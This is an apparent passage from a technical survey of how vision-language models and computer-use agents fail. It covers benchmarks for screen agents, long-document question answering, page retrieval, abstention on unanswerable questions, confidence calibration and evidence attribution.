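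In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced 204 failed OSWorld runs back to the first mistake that mattered. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) classified 122 genuine failures on five web and desktop benchmarks in a similar way.

| First decisive mistake | Zhang and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | 18% | No separate category |
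| Wrong element or badly executed action | 12% | 14% |
| Planning | 54%, including checking | 35% |
| Checking the result of an action | Counted under planning | 39% |
| Other or unclear | 16% | 11% |

Both studies attribute about one failure in eight to acting on the wrong element or in the wrong way, and far more to errors in planning and checking. In Dong and colleagues' study, the first group also includes a few cases of lost information and of faulty commands.

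This pattern depends partly on the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 144 failures to a wrong position or element, compared with 6 of 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 of 30 for Qwen 3.5. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) examined an older system, GTA1, in which o3 plans and a separate model supplies the coordinates. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the plan was right but the location model repeatedly gave the wrong coordinates. As models get better at pointing, a larger share of the remaining failures must have other causes.

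Some precise actions remained difficult even when clicking ordinary buttons was not. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports frequent failures on tasks that require pixel-accurate actions and notes that training examples for positions between individual letters are hard to produce.

The share of perception errors in the table is uncertain because it depends on how one classifies an agent that overlooks the result of its own action. The most common failure in Dong and colleagues' audit was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36 of 122 failures. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results". Dong and colleagues count this as a failure to check. *OSReward* (2026) classifies a missed error message or loading sign as a perception error, and under that rule some of the 36 cases would count as perception errors. If all of them did, perception would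 account for 30% of the failures in this audit.

A tester could check whether the model can see what a click changed by showing it the screenshots from before and after and asking what is different. If it answers correctly, it can see the difference but did not look for it during the task. As a safeguard that needs no model, Dong and colleagues propose a program that flags repeated actions on an unchanged screen. They have not tested it, and it would raise false alarms when a page is slow to load.

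Zhang and colleagues found 36 perception errors. The agent misrecognized content in 8 of them, overlooked something visible in 11, and in 14 saw the content correctly but misunderstood what it meant for the task. Better text recognition alone would therefore fix few of these failures. Agents also attempted 20 tasks designed to be impossible, when they should have said the tasks could not be done.

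These shares are rough. Zhang and colleagues' annotators could see an automatic diagnosis while they worked, which may have influenced them. Dong and colleagues used two language models to judge causes. The models agreed only moderately, and people resolved the cases where they differed.

The reasons agents fail also depend on the task, so explaining why an agent fails at a particular job requires examples of failures from that job. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents have to match a user's description, or something seen in a first-person video, with an item on a website. In its ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures came from linking the request to the wrong item, though a language model classified most of the failures.

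An agent often fails a task again even after a person explains its decisive error. Zhang and colleagues restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 144 failed runs just before that error. The agent completed 13.9% of the tasks when it received only the history of its earlier attempt, and 31.9% with a person's explanation of the error and how to avoid it. In the runs that failed despite the explanation, it must have made further mistakes or been unable to carry out the correction.

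Dong and colleagues began with 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failed and found that 16 had succeeded and 7 had impossible or broken tasks. These two groups made up 10 of the 57 OSWorld runs. One task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine without a battery. No agent can complete such tasks, so they probably account for a larger share of failures among the best agents, which fail less often. The audit did not include runs marked as successful, and any undetected failures among those would inflate scores.

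### What the program can tell the model

Many programs maintain an accessibility tree, which was designed for screen readers and similar aids. This structured list of the elements on the screen can give each element's name, type (such as button or checkbox), position and state. It may also include rows that have scrolled out of view.

For the accounting program at the start of this section, the tree could label the funnel "Filter, on" and the grey button "Approve, disabled", and could list some or all of the 28 hidden invoices. It would also give the exact coordinates of a 20-pixel icon, so an agent could click the icon without finding it in the image. Like the embedded text of a PDF, the tree is not always available. A remote desktop, for example, may reach the model only as an image.

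The tree's contents depend on the program's developers, so an icon may have no name, and a chart or drawing may appear as a single unnamed object. Dong and colleagues note that screenshots also preserve visual relationships that the tree lacks. For example, a red outline around a faulty entry may appear only in the screenshot.

Hsiao and colleagues conclude that RICO's view hierarchies, a similar kind of list, may not be a reliable input. Even after they removed the screenshots with mismatched lists, annotators based 48% of their answers only on boxes they had drawn by hand. RICO's apps are nearly a decade old, and current ones may have better hierarchies.

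Agents can now do very well without the tree. On Yutori's list, the highest entry that used it was AutoGLM-OS-9B, which scored 47.3% in August 2025. A version from the following month reached 48.0% without it, and every other entry above 47.3%, including Claude Fable 5, also worked without it. Nobody has entered a leading model both with and without the tree, so these scores don't show that it is useless.

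The tree could still be used to check what a model reads. If the chart dialog had exposed its selected option to the agent's software, a simple comparison at step 21 would have caught the false claim that "Points and Lines" was selected, before the agent drew the wrong chart.

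## Finding evidence in long documents

In a long PDF, the answer may be on two pages out of a hundred, so a model has to find those pages before it can read them. A wrong answer may come from missing the right pages or misreading them, and a better search would fix only the first problem.

### From a few pages to fifty

Early multi-page benchmarks hardly tested models' ability to search for evidence. MP-DocVQA extends DocVQA to longer documents, SlideVQA uses slide decks, and DUDE uses documents of many kinds. *MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang et al., 2024) compares all three with a new benchmark of 135 PDFs.

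| Benchmark | Average pages | Average text tokens | Questions that need several pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUDE | 5.7 | 1,832 | 2.1% |
| MP-DocVQA | 8.3 | 2,027 | None |
| SlideVQA | 20.0 | 2,031 | 13.9% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 47.5 | 21,214 | 33.7% |

A slide in SlideVQA has only about 100 tokens of text, compared with about 450 for a page in MMLongBench-Doc. Some of SlideVQA's multi-page questions also have shortcuts that let a model answer from one page.

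The questions in MMLongBench-Doc draw on evidence in text, tables, charts, images and layout. Ten researchers wrote or edited them, and removed 94 candidate questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document. About a fifth of the final questions are unanswerable. The main score, a version of F1, combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of answerable questions it gets right. In 2024, GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the models tested, 44.9%, while people scored 66.0% on a sample of 238 questions.

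Scores have risen since then, but it is hard to say which system leads. In August 2026, the highest accuracy on the official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* was 61.9%, for a model released in November 2025. Ak and colleagues reached 62.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a set of search tools. They also list 67.6% for DocLens, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DocLens's developers used their own scoring procedure. When Ak and colleagues rescored a similar system under the official rules, its score fell by about nine points.

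People reached 65.8% accuracy, and the best systems are close to that. Wrong answer keys, dozens of which Zhang later corrected, probably lowered the human score too, so coming close to it doesn't mean the task is nearly solved. None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

### Artificial reports with known answers

Long real-world documents also tend to have denser tables and harder questions, so a low score on them has several possible causes. Verma and colleagues tried to separate these causes by generating the documents for SynthDocBench, released in July 2026. Its 200 reports average 51 pages, about 20,600 words and 17 charts.

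A language model writes each report on a given topic. A program then chooses one of six layouts, such as a magazine or a dashboard. It makes 40% of these choices entirely at random, so that a model can't infer the layout from the topic. The program draws each chart and stores its data in a hidden record, from which it derives the answer key. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the questions and accepted 96.

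The benchmark has 1,788 questions of three kinds. Chart questions require one chart or table, multi-step questions require combining two to four pieces of evidence, and chart-and-text questions require connecting a chart with a statement in a distant section. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Charts | Multi-step | Chart and text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.9 | 78.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
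| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 71.3 | 69.0 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.2 | 61.1 | 50.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 38.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.6 | 39.7 | 29.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.1 |

Gemini scored highest on every kind of question. Verma and colleagues warn that it may have seen many similar charts in training, because they made their charts with common web software. Seven of the eight models did worse on questions that connect a chart with distant text than on the other two kinds.

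The prompt also affected the scores. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences and told the model to say so if the answer was not in the document. Removing it raised Claude's score from 31.4% to 42.2% and GPT-4o's from 38.6% to 42.0%, which eliminated Claude's seven-point deficit against GPT-4o. Gemini's score hardly changed.

SynthDocBench is less informative about how document length affects accuracy than its design suggests. Verma and colleagues state in the abstract that accuracy falls sharply as documents get longer, but their tables group scores by difficulty, question type and position, not by length. The reports also vary little in length. The longest has 91 pages, and the word counts range from about 17,000 to 25,000.

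### Extracted text against page images

Verma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the extracted text of the reports instead of the page images. On multi-step questions its accuracy rose from 36.0% to 79.8%, but on chart questions it fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

The chart result is unsurprising, since the extracted text leaves out the graphics. The multi-step result shows that GPT-4o could combine several facts from a long report when given the text, so its low score must have come mostly from failing to find or read those facts in the images.

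The comparison's flaws do not threaten this conclusion. Verma and colleagues excluded 263 text-based responses that they could not process, but even if all of them were wrong answers to multi-step questions, the text score would still be about 45%. They also cut the text at 60,000 characters, roughly half of an average report, so the full text might have produced a higher score.

Results vary with the model and the documents. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus also did better on MMLongBench-Doc with OCR text than with images, and DISCO's OCR pipeline narrowly beat direct reading on DUDE. But in tests by Ak and colleagues, two small Qwen3.5 models scored 13 to 17 points higher on MMLongBench-Doc with images. Newer VLMs may be better at handling many page images, and the generated reports may state more of their evidence in prose than real documents do.

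### Packing several pages into one image

The SynthDocBench tests stacked five pages into one tall image by default, but Verma and colleagues varied the number of pages per image for three models.

| Pages per image | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 37.4% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 39.6% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 38.6% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 35.4% | 31.2% |

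Gemini's score more than doubled, although packing pages into one image makes the print smaller. Each image could be at most 7,900 pixels high. Ten A4 pages stacked at 144 dots per inch would be 16,840 pixels high, so the software would have to shrink them to about 68 dots per inch.

Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini needs to be given several pages together. The chart results do not fit that conclusion, because Gemini's accuracy also rose from 45.1% to 83.8% on chart questions, which need only one chart.

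A hidden limit on the number of images is another possible cause. An average report becomes 51 images at one page per image but only six at ten pages per image, so a limit of 20, for example, would remove more than half the report in the first case and nothing in the second. The appendix on these experiments lists no such limit, only maximums of 120 pages per document and 7,900 pixels and 4 megabytes per image. A limit in the shared test software should also have lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Claude, which barely changed.

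A limit specific to Gemini is still possible, but it could not explain everything. With five pages per image, Gemini did as well on charts near the end of a report as on those near the beginning, so it seems to have received every page. Yet putting ten pages in each image added another seven points. Scores by chart position for the single-page images would help show whether such a limit exists, because accuracy would drop sharply on late charts if Gemini had never received them.

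The ranking depends on how many pages are put in each image. Gemini was half a point behind GPT-4o with one page per image and 44 points ahead with ten. It still leads by about 40 points with each model at its best setting, but Verma and colleagues did not vary the number of pages per image for the other five models, any of which might gain as much as Gemini did. A fair comparison would tune this number for each model on separate documents.

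Older results have the same problem. In the original MMLongBench-Doc tests, GPT-4o received every page as a separate image, while Claude 3 Opus received the pages combined into 20 images. The open models received them combined into only one or five images, so much of the print must have been illegible.

Limits in commercial services can also look like weaknesses in the model. Anthropic's interface accepted at most 100 images per request, so Ak and colleagues had to merge the pages of longer documents. When they sent whole PDFs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on LongDocURL was 42.6 points lower for documents of 125 to 150 pages than for those of 50 to 75, mostly because the service rejected the requests and each rejection scored zero. Splitting the documents into parts the service would accept and combining the answers did not raise the score, so the limit was not the only obstacle.

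### Does the position of the evidence matter?

Language models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text. To look for this effect, Verma and colleagues split the 597 chart questions into three groups by the chart's position among the charts in its report.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
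| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4% | 57.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.4% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

The middle third was hardest for five of the eight models. Four models did worse on late charts than on early ones, though Gemini's decline was only 0.4 points. (The abstract, which counts six models, gives a decline for five.)

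Most of these differences are under 8 to 10 points, which could easily be chance with about 200 questions in each group. Qwen3.5-VL-122B's drop of 18.5 points from early to middle is clearly larger, and Claude's drop of 11.7 points from early to late is probably real. The table supports a position effect in some models, but not a general rule that the middle is hardest.

In 2024, Ma and colleagues found a more regular pattern, with almost all the models they tested scoring highest when the evidence was on the first pages and lower as the page number rose. But only long documents have an 80th page, so the drop may reflect document length as well as position. Researchers could separate the two by moving the same page to different places in one document and repeating the question.

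### Separating search from interpretation

The most direct way to find out why a model fails is to give it the right pages and ask again. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine models in October 2026. People wrote all 15,000 questions in the data set and marked the supporting pages. The results below are for 1,452 test questions, with half credit for partly correct answers. "Retrieved" means the three pages that a search program ranked highest.

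| Model | No pages | Right pages | Retrieved | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
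| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

The strongest models now lose more points interpreting the right pages than finding them. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 20.9 points short of a perfect score when given all pages, and 18.3 points short when given only the right ones. This 2.6-point difference somewhat understates the effect of searching, because more than a quarter of the test questions are about charts in single-page files, which require no search. On the remaining questions, Opus scored about 3.6 points lower with the whole document than with only the right pages.

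Search was a much larger problem for weaker models. Muse Glimmer roughly equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the right pages but lost 20.7 points when it had to go through every page. The test conditions may explain part of that loss. Sourati and colleagues split any document of more than eight pages into batches and had the model combine its findings, and they limited Muse Glimmer to 16,384 tokens at a time.

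Retrieval can also fail, either because the search program misses a page or because the model misuses the pages it receives. When the three retrieved pages included all the right ones, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 2 to 4 points lower than with the right pages alone. They scored 35 to 39 points lower when at least one right page was missing.

The Gemini models often failed even when the search had worked. When the three retrieved pages included all the right ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but gave a wrong value from it. The prompt and image resolution were the same in both tests, so the irrelevant pages probably interfered with reading the relevant one. Sending fewer pages might fix this, but a better search program would not.

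Tables caused the most trouble. The nine models averaged only 28.9% on tables from financial reports, even when given the right pages. GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% on these questions with the page images alone, and 68.5% when Sourati and colleagues added hand-made transcripts of the relevant tables. The transcripts also identified which table to use, so the gain does not come from better reading alone, but it shows that GPT-5.4 could answer many of these questions once someone had found and transcribed the table.

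Every model failed to fully answer the same 9.2% of the questions, even with the right pages. Some of those questions may have wrong answer keys, since Sourati and colleagues reviewed the annotations but did not measure their error rate.

### How page retrieval works, and when it misses

The search programs in these tests compare the question with images of the pages. ColPali, one of the best known, turns each token of the question and each patch of a page into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For a question with vectors q₁, q₂, … and a page with vectors p₁, p₂, …, the score is

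s(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ).

The program matches each part of the question with the most similar patch on the page and adds up the similarities. A page that contains all the right terms can therefore score highly even if those terms are unrelated to each other there. In a company report, last year's balance sheet looks almost as relevant as this year's.

On VELD-QA's multi-page documents, ColPali's top three pages included 82.9% of the right pages, compared with 88.3% for the related program ColQwen2 and 63.3% for a program that searched only the text. ColPali's rate fell from 88.2% in documents of up to 20 pages to 78.9% in those of 101 to 300. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra received pages from ColPali and the others from ColQwen2, so the table above slightly understates what the strongest models can do with retrieved pages.

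Evidence is much harder to find when a question needs several pages. In *VL-DocIR*, Ott, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test with 271,760 machine-written queries and 388,548 page images. A search succeeds only if it finds every page the query needs. These are the success rates within the first five results for one of the best combinations of methods.

| Location of the evidence | All pages found |
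|---|---|
| One page | 93.4% |
| Adjacent pages of one document | 71.4% |
| Nearby pages of one document | 69.0% |
| Distant pages of one document | 66.3% |
| Different documents | 27.6% |

If the program found each of two pages independently 93.4% of the time, it would find both 87% of the time. The actual rates are much lower, probably because each page matches only part of the query. How far apart the pages were within a document made little difference. The program had to search the whole collection, so the rates would probably be higher if it searched only a single known PDF. The benchmark does not test whether a model can answer the question once the pages are found.

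Many published retrieval scores don't show whether a program found all the evidence a question needs. Ak and colleagues, for example, count a search as successful if the top five pages include at least one page of evidence. Their best program succeeded 91.3% of the time on MMLongBench-Doc by that measure, but a third of the benchmark's questions need more than one page.

### Letting the model search

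An agent can look at a page, notice what is missing and search again. Ak and colleagues gave models tools for searching the text and opening pages, tables and figures. With these tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.5% on MMLongBench-Doc, up from 53.3% with the best fixed retrieval method. The small Qwen3.5-4B did worse with the tools (47.1%) than with images of all the pages (52.6%), perhaps because it chose the wrong items to open.

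A model can also search a document using a list of summaries. *VistaTree* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B to divide each document into sections, summarise them and group the summaries under broader topics. The model then rewrites each summary in light of its neighbours. Without this step, two sections of a clinical report might both have the summary "liver function test results", even though they concern different doses.

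On LongDocURL, the model scored 43.2 when it could see all the section summaries at once and 38.5 when it had to start from the broad topics and work down. It scored 52.2 when given 30 consecutive pages that included the evidence, and 58.1 when given only the pages with the evidence. This small model had substantial trouble both finding the right part of the document and ignoring irrelevant pages.

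Additional searching can be expensive. Sourati and colleagues compared several systems that all used GPT-5.4.

| Method | Change from top-3 retrieval | Cost relative to top-3 retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right pages only | +4.5 points | Lower |
| SimpleDoc | +3.5 points | 20 times |
| MDocAgent | +2.2 points | 2.6 times |
| DocLens | +2.1 points (may be chance) | 66 times |
| All pages | −2.0 points (may be chance) | About 10 times |

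The gains came mainly from questions about tables. Most of SimpleDoc's cost comes from summarising every page in advance, so each question would cost much less for an office that asks many about the same document.

Very long documents remain difficult with any of these methods. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions on documents of up to 2,303 pages. The best system answered 44.0% correctly, and two models that read up to a million tokens at once scored 4 to 7 points lower.

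## Missing answers and evidence that can be checked

A VLM that finds nothing relevant in a document can still write a fluent answer. To guard against this, the model can decline when the document lacks the answer, and it can point to the page or region that supports each answer it gives (attribution) so that a person can check it.

### Questions the document cannot answer

A question can be unanswerable for several reasons, and each calls for a different reply. These examples use the invoice from the first section.

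| Problem | Question | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Absent value | By what date must the office pay? | The invoice gives no date. |
| False premise | How large was the discount on the lamps? | The invoice shows no discount. |
| Wrong page | What did toner cost in January? | This page doesn't cover January. |
| Redacted figure | Which bank account, if a black bar covers the number? | The number is hidden. |

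For the January question, the model shouldn't answer that the figure doesn't exist, because it may be on a page that the search missed. A question's premise can also be only partly false. Zhang describes one that asks for "another two companies" when only one more contact fits.

Hiding a number doesn't always make a question unanswerable. If the black bar covered the toner's unit price, a reader could still divide the line total, 288.00, by the quantity, 6, and get 48.00.

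Hiding figures in an image can also reveal which questions are unanswerable. *TUBench* makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells. According to *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a simple classifier could pick out the unanswerable items with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the question instead. It replaces a name or other term with one of the same type from elsewhere in the document, so the question still looks plausible.

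### Scoring refusals

Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in a test are unanswerable. Model A always answers, model B declines too readily, and model C always declines.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 64 | 46 | 0 |
| Answerable: wrong | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Answerable: declined (needless refusals) | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Unanswerable: answered (false answers) | 20 | 2 | 0 |
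| Accuracy | 64% | 64% | 20% |
| F1 | 71.1% | 69.7% | 0% |

A and B have the same accuracy, but A gives 36 wrong answers, while B gives 6 wrong answers and 30 needless refusals. B is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than a needless refusal, as it usually does when the answer triggers a payment.

The F1 here follows MMLongBench-Doc and combines precision (64 of 100 given answers right for A, 46 of 52 for B) with recall (64 and 46 of the 80 answerable questions). False answers lower precision and needless refusals lower recall, so C scores zero. But A's F1 is slightly higher than B's, so F1 alone still can't show whether a model's mistakes are false answers or needless refusals.

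Another method pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark that *Dr. No* (2026) uses, gives a "dual accuracy" point only if the model answers the first version and declines the second, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

The scorer also has to decide what counts as declining to answer. In the revised MMLongBench-Doc, a response that declines but then offers the nearest available figure counts as an answer.

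### False answers and needless refusals

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured both kinds of error on questions adapted from MMLongBench-Doc. They kept 837 answerable questions and made 689 unanswerable ones by hiding evidence, altering numbers or table columns, adding contradictory captions, or asking about periods the document doesn't cover. Two VLMs checked each altered question, and people reviewed the ones where the two disagreed.

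The ordinary prompt allowed the model to decline to answer but did not emphasize this option. The strict prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers. In the last row, a second agent checked each answer and could replace it with a refusal. The refusal rates for answerable questions are derived from the study's other published rates.

| Model and set-up | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: answered |
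|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 67.3% | 2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strict | 64.6% | 9% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5, ordinary | 62.9% | 1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5, strict | 61.2% | 7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ordinary | 58.2% | 1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, strict | 59.8% | 7% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with checker, ordinary | 46.2% | 42% | 14.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models answered nearly every question. A program that always declined would have had 45% overall accuracy, about the same as Claude and ten points above GPT-5.

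The strict prompt cut Claude's false answers by 54 points. Its correct answers fell by less than 3 points even though it declined 7 points more of the answerable questions, so it would probably have got most of those extra questions wrong anyway. Adding the checker reduced correct answers much more, to fewer than half of the answerable questions.

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that better prompts are not enough and that models need training in when to decline, but their results support prompting more strongly than this conclusion suggests. They also state that every model still answered most of the unanswerable questions, but with a strict prompt, only Qwen did so on these documents.

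The exact rates are uncertain because the scorer detected refusals by looking for set phrases and may have counted an unusually worded refusal as a false answer. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may decline to answer more often.

With the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 86% of the questions whose evidence was hidden, 71% of those with altered evidence, 65% of those about periods not covered and 38% of those with a contradictory caption. The 86% may overstate how well it would do on ordinary documents, because a masked passage or missing page is a visible clue, like TUBench's blank cells. A contradiction is harder to notice because the page contains an answer, and the model has to see that another part of the page conflicts with it.

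Models may also recognise that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. *From Knowing to Abstaining* therefore tests each model twice, once by asking the question and once by asking whether the image contains enough information to answer it. An office that used only the second method would learn little about how often the model declines to answer in normal use.

Training a model to decline can make it lose answers it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Jinyuan Zhang, 2026) counts these losses for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions. With one existing training method, the model correctly refused 64.7% of the unanswerable questions but lost 62 right answers. Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and adds a small classifier that can overrule its answer. This raised correct refusals to 74.1% and reduced the lost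 answers to 8. The test did not use long documents, where the same count would be useful.

### Does stated confidence predict errors?

An office could also ask the model how confident it is and set aside the answers it is unsure of. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But to set aside doubtful answers, it is enough that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

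On documents, confidence scores help some models avoid false answers. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5 with each answer and treated any score of 3 or less as a refusal. With the ordinary prompt, this cut GPT-5's false answers from 98.0% to 41.4%, while its right answers fell by only 1.2 points. The rule rejected about 9% of its answers to answerable questions, so most of those rejected answers must have been wrong. Claude's false answers fell from 83.0% to 47.2%, but Qwen's fell only from 96.4% to 86.4%.

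The threshold of 3 worked best on these same questions, so it may do worse on new ones. How well it works also depends on the material. For Claude, it caught 53% of the unanswerable questions on documents but only 27% on a companion set of science questions with pictures.

Software can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the words in its answer, without asking the model to state it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about photographs. The model's average confidence was 99.9% and its accuracy was 55.6%, which gave an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.443. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, so a threshold below 90% would have let every error through.

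*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was well calibrated on questions about videos, with a calibration error of only 0.018. Setting aside the least confident answers cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, but the system then answered only 63.7% of the questions. Neither result involves documents, and the two differ so much that an office would have to measure calibration on its own model and paperwork.

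A single confidence score also can't separate uncertainty about what is in the image from uncertainty about the reasoning. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to report a score for each. On the invoice, high confidence in the addition could be justified even if the model had misread 288.00 as 238.00. Confidence can also come from language patterns alone. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of data extraction from documents, describes a test that blanks the image and checks whether the confidence stays the same. If a model reports the same confidence in a due date with a blank page as with the invoice, that confidence isn't based on the invoice.

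### Right answers with wrong evidence

Attribution lets a person check an answer without rereading the document, but only if the cited region is correct. Suppose a model correctly answers that the office owes 381.00 euros but points to the shaded box with last month's order. Someone who checks that box finds 240.00 and 62.00, and may reject the correct answer or waste time looking for its source.

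A wrong answer with a real but irrelevant source is more dangerous. If the model answers 302.00 and points to the same box, the figures in the box add up to 302.00, so a checker who only compares the answer with the box will approve it. To catch the mistake, they also have to check whether the box is for the right order.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models get both the answer and the source right. It has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs averaging 41 pages, and the model must draw a box around each piece of evidence. Strict attributed accuracy is the share of responses in which an LLM judge gives the answer at least 4 out of 5 and the evidence passes. The evidence passes if the boxes match at least 60% of the crucial regions or if the judge finds that the boxed evidence supports the answer.

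| Model | Average answer score | Strict attributed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The top three models score almost the same on answers alone but differ by up to 58 points when their evidence is scored too. Between 35% and 52% of the failures, depending on the model, were right answers that cited the wrong page or element. In only 1% to 5% of failures did the model find the right element but draw a box that fitted it badly.

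Ma, Li and colleagues conclude that models choose the wrong evidence rather than draw inaccurate boxes around the right evidence. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because, in their example, some of Qwen3-VL-235B's boxes enclosed blank paper, which suggests that the model had trouble with coordinates. A badly misplaced box could also land on a neighbouring element and be counted as the wrong evidence.

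*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* avoids coordinates by having the model quote the supporting text, which software then finds on the page. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's strict attributed accuracy from 22.4 to 33.8. The best model of about that size in CiteVQA scored 11.1 when it had to give coordinates. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that some models can identify evidence they can't locate by coordinates.

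### DocAttriBench

*DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger data set for single pages. It has 295,554 questions on 237,418 page images from eight public sources, including DocVQA and SlideVQA, and 10,535 of the questions are for testing.

A program chose the correct region for each question. It covered one element of the page at a time, such as a paragraph or table, and measured how much less likely a VLM then found the known answer. For an answer of N tokens, the perplexity is

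ρ = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ)),

where P(tᵢ) is the probability of each token given the page and the tokens before it. An element's score is

Δ = log ρ(element covered) − log ρ(full page).

The program picked the element with the highest score. It dropped the question if the runner-up was within 0.1 of that score, or if the highest score was below 0.1, which means that covering the element lowered the typical token's probability by less than about 10%. Three people checked samples from each source. In the DocVQA sample, the program's choice matched theirs for 98.9% of the questions it kept.

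The benchmark has three tasks: answer the question and draw a box, draw a box for a supplied answer, or draw a box without answering. Like ScreenQA, it scores a box by its overlap with the reference box, but the overlap must exceed 0.5 instead of 0.1. The table gives results for the first task, averaged over the seven test sources.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
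| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 58.8 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on DocAttriBench | 58.5 | 65.6 | 37.0 |

Training more than quadrupled the small model's box score, which put it well ahead of a model four times its size. The small model's average answer accuracy hardly changed, but its accuracy on the DocVQA questions fell from 67.7% to 61.9%.

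Whether a model's box is correct seems almost unrelated to whether its answer is correct. If the two were independent, Qwen3-VL-32B would get both right about 26% of the time (0.640 × 0.404), and the actual figure was 25.9%. However, errors in scoring the answers may hide a real link, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 67.0% on the DocVQA questions here but scores well above 90 on DocVQA itself. In CiteVQA, answers tended to be better when the evidence was better.

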